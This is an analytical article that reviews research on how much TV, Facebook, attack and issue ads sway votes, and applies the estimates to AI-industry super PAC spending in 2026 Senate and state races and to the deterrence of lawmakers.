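The best evidence that ads affect election results comes from television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. Their stricter method compares neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Voters in these counties are usually similar, but they see different numbers of ads because stations sell airtime by market. If a party does better in the county where it has more ads, the ads are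 a likely reason.

| Office | Gain in vote share from a lead of 100 airings | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 points | $365 |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points | $125 |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 points | Not given |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points | Not given |

Sides and colleagues attribute the pattern to what voters already know. In surveys, 15% of people could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 37% for Senate candidates. An ad about a lesser-known candidate is more likely to tell viewers something new. They found little sign that television ads changed which party's supporters turned out, so most of the effect probably came from persuasion.

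### Why the estimates differ

The estimate that television ads cost $200 a vote is compatible with the finding that Facebook ads had no detectable effect. At that price, $1,000 of television ads buys five votes, or ten net votes if they all come from the opponent. The Facebook experiment's best estimate was about 14 net votes per $1,000, but this was too noisy to distinguish from zero, even with tens of thousands of participants. The difference between the two media may therefore be smaller than the headlines on these studies suggest.

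Timing has a less consistent effect. Sides and colleagues found that summer television ads made no difference by election day, whereas ads in September and October did. Acronym's ads had their largest effects on early voting, and *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* gives February 2020 as the month when Acronym spent the most on persuasion. Early ads reach people before they make up their minds, but people may forget them, while late ads are fresh in people's memories but compete with many others.

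Most of America PAC's money for Texas came late, when the competition was intense. The Wesleyan Media Project counted over $112 million of advertising in the Texas Senate race from 8 to 27 September. Texas voters had also heard a lot about Ken Paxton during the Republican primary. They may have been almost as hard to persuade as voters in a presidential election, even though this was a Senate race.

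The effect of a campaign's ads also depends on how much the opponent advertises. The television estimates measure the effect of having more ads than the opponent, and two equally large campaigns roughly cancel out. An experiment can isolate the effect of particular ads by changing what some people see while the rest of the campaign continues, but the result still depends on how much other advertising those people see. This is one reason an ad might have a bigger effect in a state treasurer's race with little advertising than in a Senate race where both parties are spending heavily.

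### Attack ads

Research gives little support to campaign consultants' common claim that attack ads work. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) reviewed a literature that had more than doubled since an earlier assessment. People remembered negative campaigns better, but the studies did not show that such campaigns were an effective way to win votes. The studies also provided no reliable evidence that negative campaigns reduced turnout overall.

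Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* explains that when attacks lower opinions of their target, they tend to lower opinions of the attacker even more. A candidate may face less of this backlash if a super PAC makes the attack, although many Texans must have known whom Elon Musk supported.

In the 2016 ad experiments, attack ads moved vote intentions 2.8 points more than positive ads (standard error 1.6), according to the table in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. They did slightly worse on candidate ratings. Ads from outside groups moved vote intentions 2.3 points less than ads from the campaigns (standard error 1.3). None of these differences is statistically significant. Attack ads may still have a modest advantage, but the results are no evidence that a super PAC delivers attacks more effectively than a candidate can.

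But America PAC was mainly trying to raise turnout. Washington Monthly quotes the 2007 review's finding that negative campaigns may bring out partisans and discourage independents. Only nine studies tested this, and the result was not statistically significant. Acronym's largely anti-Trump campaign had a similar pattern, with Biden supporters voting slightly more and Trump supporters slightly less. Attack ads aimed at turnout could therefore plausibly work, but the gain is likely to be a fraction of a percentage point.

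### Issue ads and data centers

Build American AI wanted to change opinions on a policy rather than elect a candidate. Ads might have more influence on that kind of opinion, because viewers can't judge a data center by party label as easily as they can a Senate candidate.

The closest experiment is Kalla and Broockman's *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2022). They randomly assigned more than 31,000 voters to see three weeks of interest groups' television ads about immigration or discrimination against transgender people. The voters remembered the ads, but three of the four ads hardly changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day after it stopped running.

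If the effects of data center ads fade this quickly, a September campaign would have little effect on public opinion by the time state legislatures meet in January. On this evidence, Build American AI's plan to continue its campaign into 2027 makes more sense than a single burst of ads before the election. But the group would have to keep paying for ads, and people who hear about a local project from their neighbors may hear the opposite message.

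None of these experiments tested an ad about data centers. The evidence on those messages comes mostly from polls and operatives' own accounts. National opposition to local data centers grew in 2026 even though the industry was already running ads supporting them in several states, but it might have grown faster without the ads.

No published study has tested the ads against data centers in this way either. Sherrod Brown's attacks on Jon Husted resemble the exception that Kalla and Broockman found for unpopular positions. Husted had supported tax breaks that many voters disliked, and an ad could tell them of his support if they didn't know about it. There is less reason to expect the ads to persuade voters where both candidates opposed unrestricted construction, as in the Ohio governor's race.

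A useful test would randomly assign towns or households to see an ad about jobs, an ad about electricity bills or no ad, and then survey people about data centers a few weeks later. Surveying them right after they watched would mostly measure whether they had paid attention. The survey should also include a question about a project in their own area.

### What $9.4 million could do in Texas

These studies can give a rough idea of what a super PAC might gain by spending, for example, $9.4 million against James Talarico. That is more than the $2.4 million that America PAC had reported in Texas by 11 September, but less than its estimated total of $32 million.

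About 9.89 million Texans voted in the Senate race, judging by the candidates' vote totals and percentages, so the $9.4 million budget comes to 95 cents per voter. Acronym spent about $2.68 for each person on its list, including those Facebook could not match. At that rate, $9.4 million would cover about 3.5 million Texans.

The lowest published estimate is Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero. If all 3.5 million people on the list lean toward Paxton and the ads raise their turnout by 0.4 points, as Acronym's ads did among Biden leaners, Paxton would gain 14,000 votes. At the television study's $200 per vote, he would gain 47,000, and Talarico's lead would shrink by twice that number if all of those voters switched from him to Paxton. The largest result in the table comes from the Facebook experiment's upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000.

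| Effect | Calculation | Reduction in Talarico's lead | Share of his margin of 1,196,376 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No average effect (Kalla and Broockman) | $9.4 million × 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Higher turnout (Aggarwal and colleagues) | 3.5 million people × 0.4% | 14,000 | 1% |
| Television persuasion (Sides and colleagues) | $9.4 million ÷ $200 × 2 | 94,000 | 8% |
| Upper limit for Facebook ads (Allcott and colleagues) | 9,400 × 30 net votes | 282,000 | 24% |

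The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Ads worked as well in Texas in 2026 as they did in the earlier elections.
- Prices had not risen since 2016 for television or 2020 for digital ads.
- The whole budget paid for showing ads, with nothing for consultants or production.
- Each extra dollar worked as well as the one before it.
- Talarico's side did not respond by buying more ads.

Most of these assumptions make the effect look too large. For example, prices rise, and super PACs pay more for television than candidates do. A super PAC could exceed the estimates by finding unusually receptive voters, but it would need an effect several times the upper limit in the table to change the winner.

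That upper limit is also a poor guide to what a campaign should expect, because it depends on which Facebook ads the researchers counted as presidential. A narrower definition raises it from 30 to 77 net votes per $1,000. At the higher figure, America PAC's estimated $32 million would have produced nearly 2.5 million net votes, equal to a quarter of everyone who voted, which is implausible. The more credible television estimate gives 320,000 net votes for the same money, about 27% of the margin.

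The same small effects could matter a great deal in a closer race. At $125 per vote, the $1.5 million Building the Future spent for Ty Masterson in Kansas would have gained him 12,000 votes, changing the margin by 24,000 if they came from his opponent. Masterson narrowly lost anyway, but a group that can't predict which races will be that close has some reason to spend in many races.

### Influence on lawmakers

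A group may also spend money to influence politicians once they are in office. If legislators expect a vote for AI regulation to bring millions of dollars in attack ads, some may vote differently even if the ads would barely hurt them. Their choice depends on how effective they believe ads are, and they may get that belief from consultants who sell advertising.

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models how an interest group can gain a politician's support by threatening to help the opponent. If the threat works, the group never has to pay, so its visible spending understates its influence. The model also predicts that groups with narrow interests will give mostly to candidates who are likely to win easily, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in US House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's preference for safe candidates fits the pattern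 quite well, though a group that only wanted friendly relations with future members would make the same choice.

Some experimental evidence suggests that politicians respond to threats. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler sent randomly selected state legislators letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Fact-checkers and others were later less likely to question the accuracy of those legislators' statements. The experiment covered almost 1,200 legislators in nine states, but false statements that drew public criticism were rare in every group. Speaking more carefully is also easier for a politician than giving up a bill that voters like.

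Evidence on whether AI campaign spending deters politicians is mostly anecdotal. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores did not visibly deter other candidates from supporting regulation. The crypto bill that Congress passed after the 2024 election is a more promising example of deterrence, but Fairshake had also helped elect members friendly to the crypto industry, so the bill's passage does not show that anyone voted for it out of fear.

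Deterrence is hard to observe because a frightened legislator may never introduce a bill and will rarely admit why. Researchers could compare legislators' positions before and after a super PAC attacked someone in a similar district, using legislators who faced little risk of an attack as a control group. They would also have to account for the possibility that some politicians have become more afraid of accepting the AI industry's help than of losing it.
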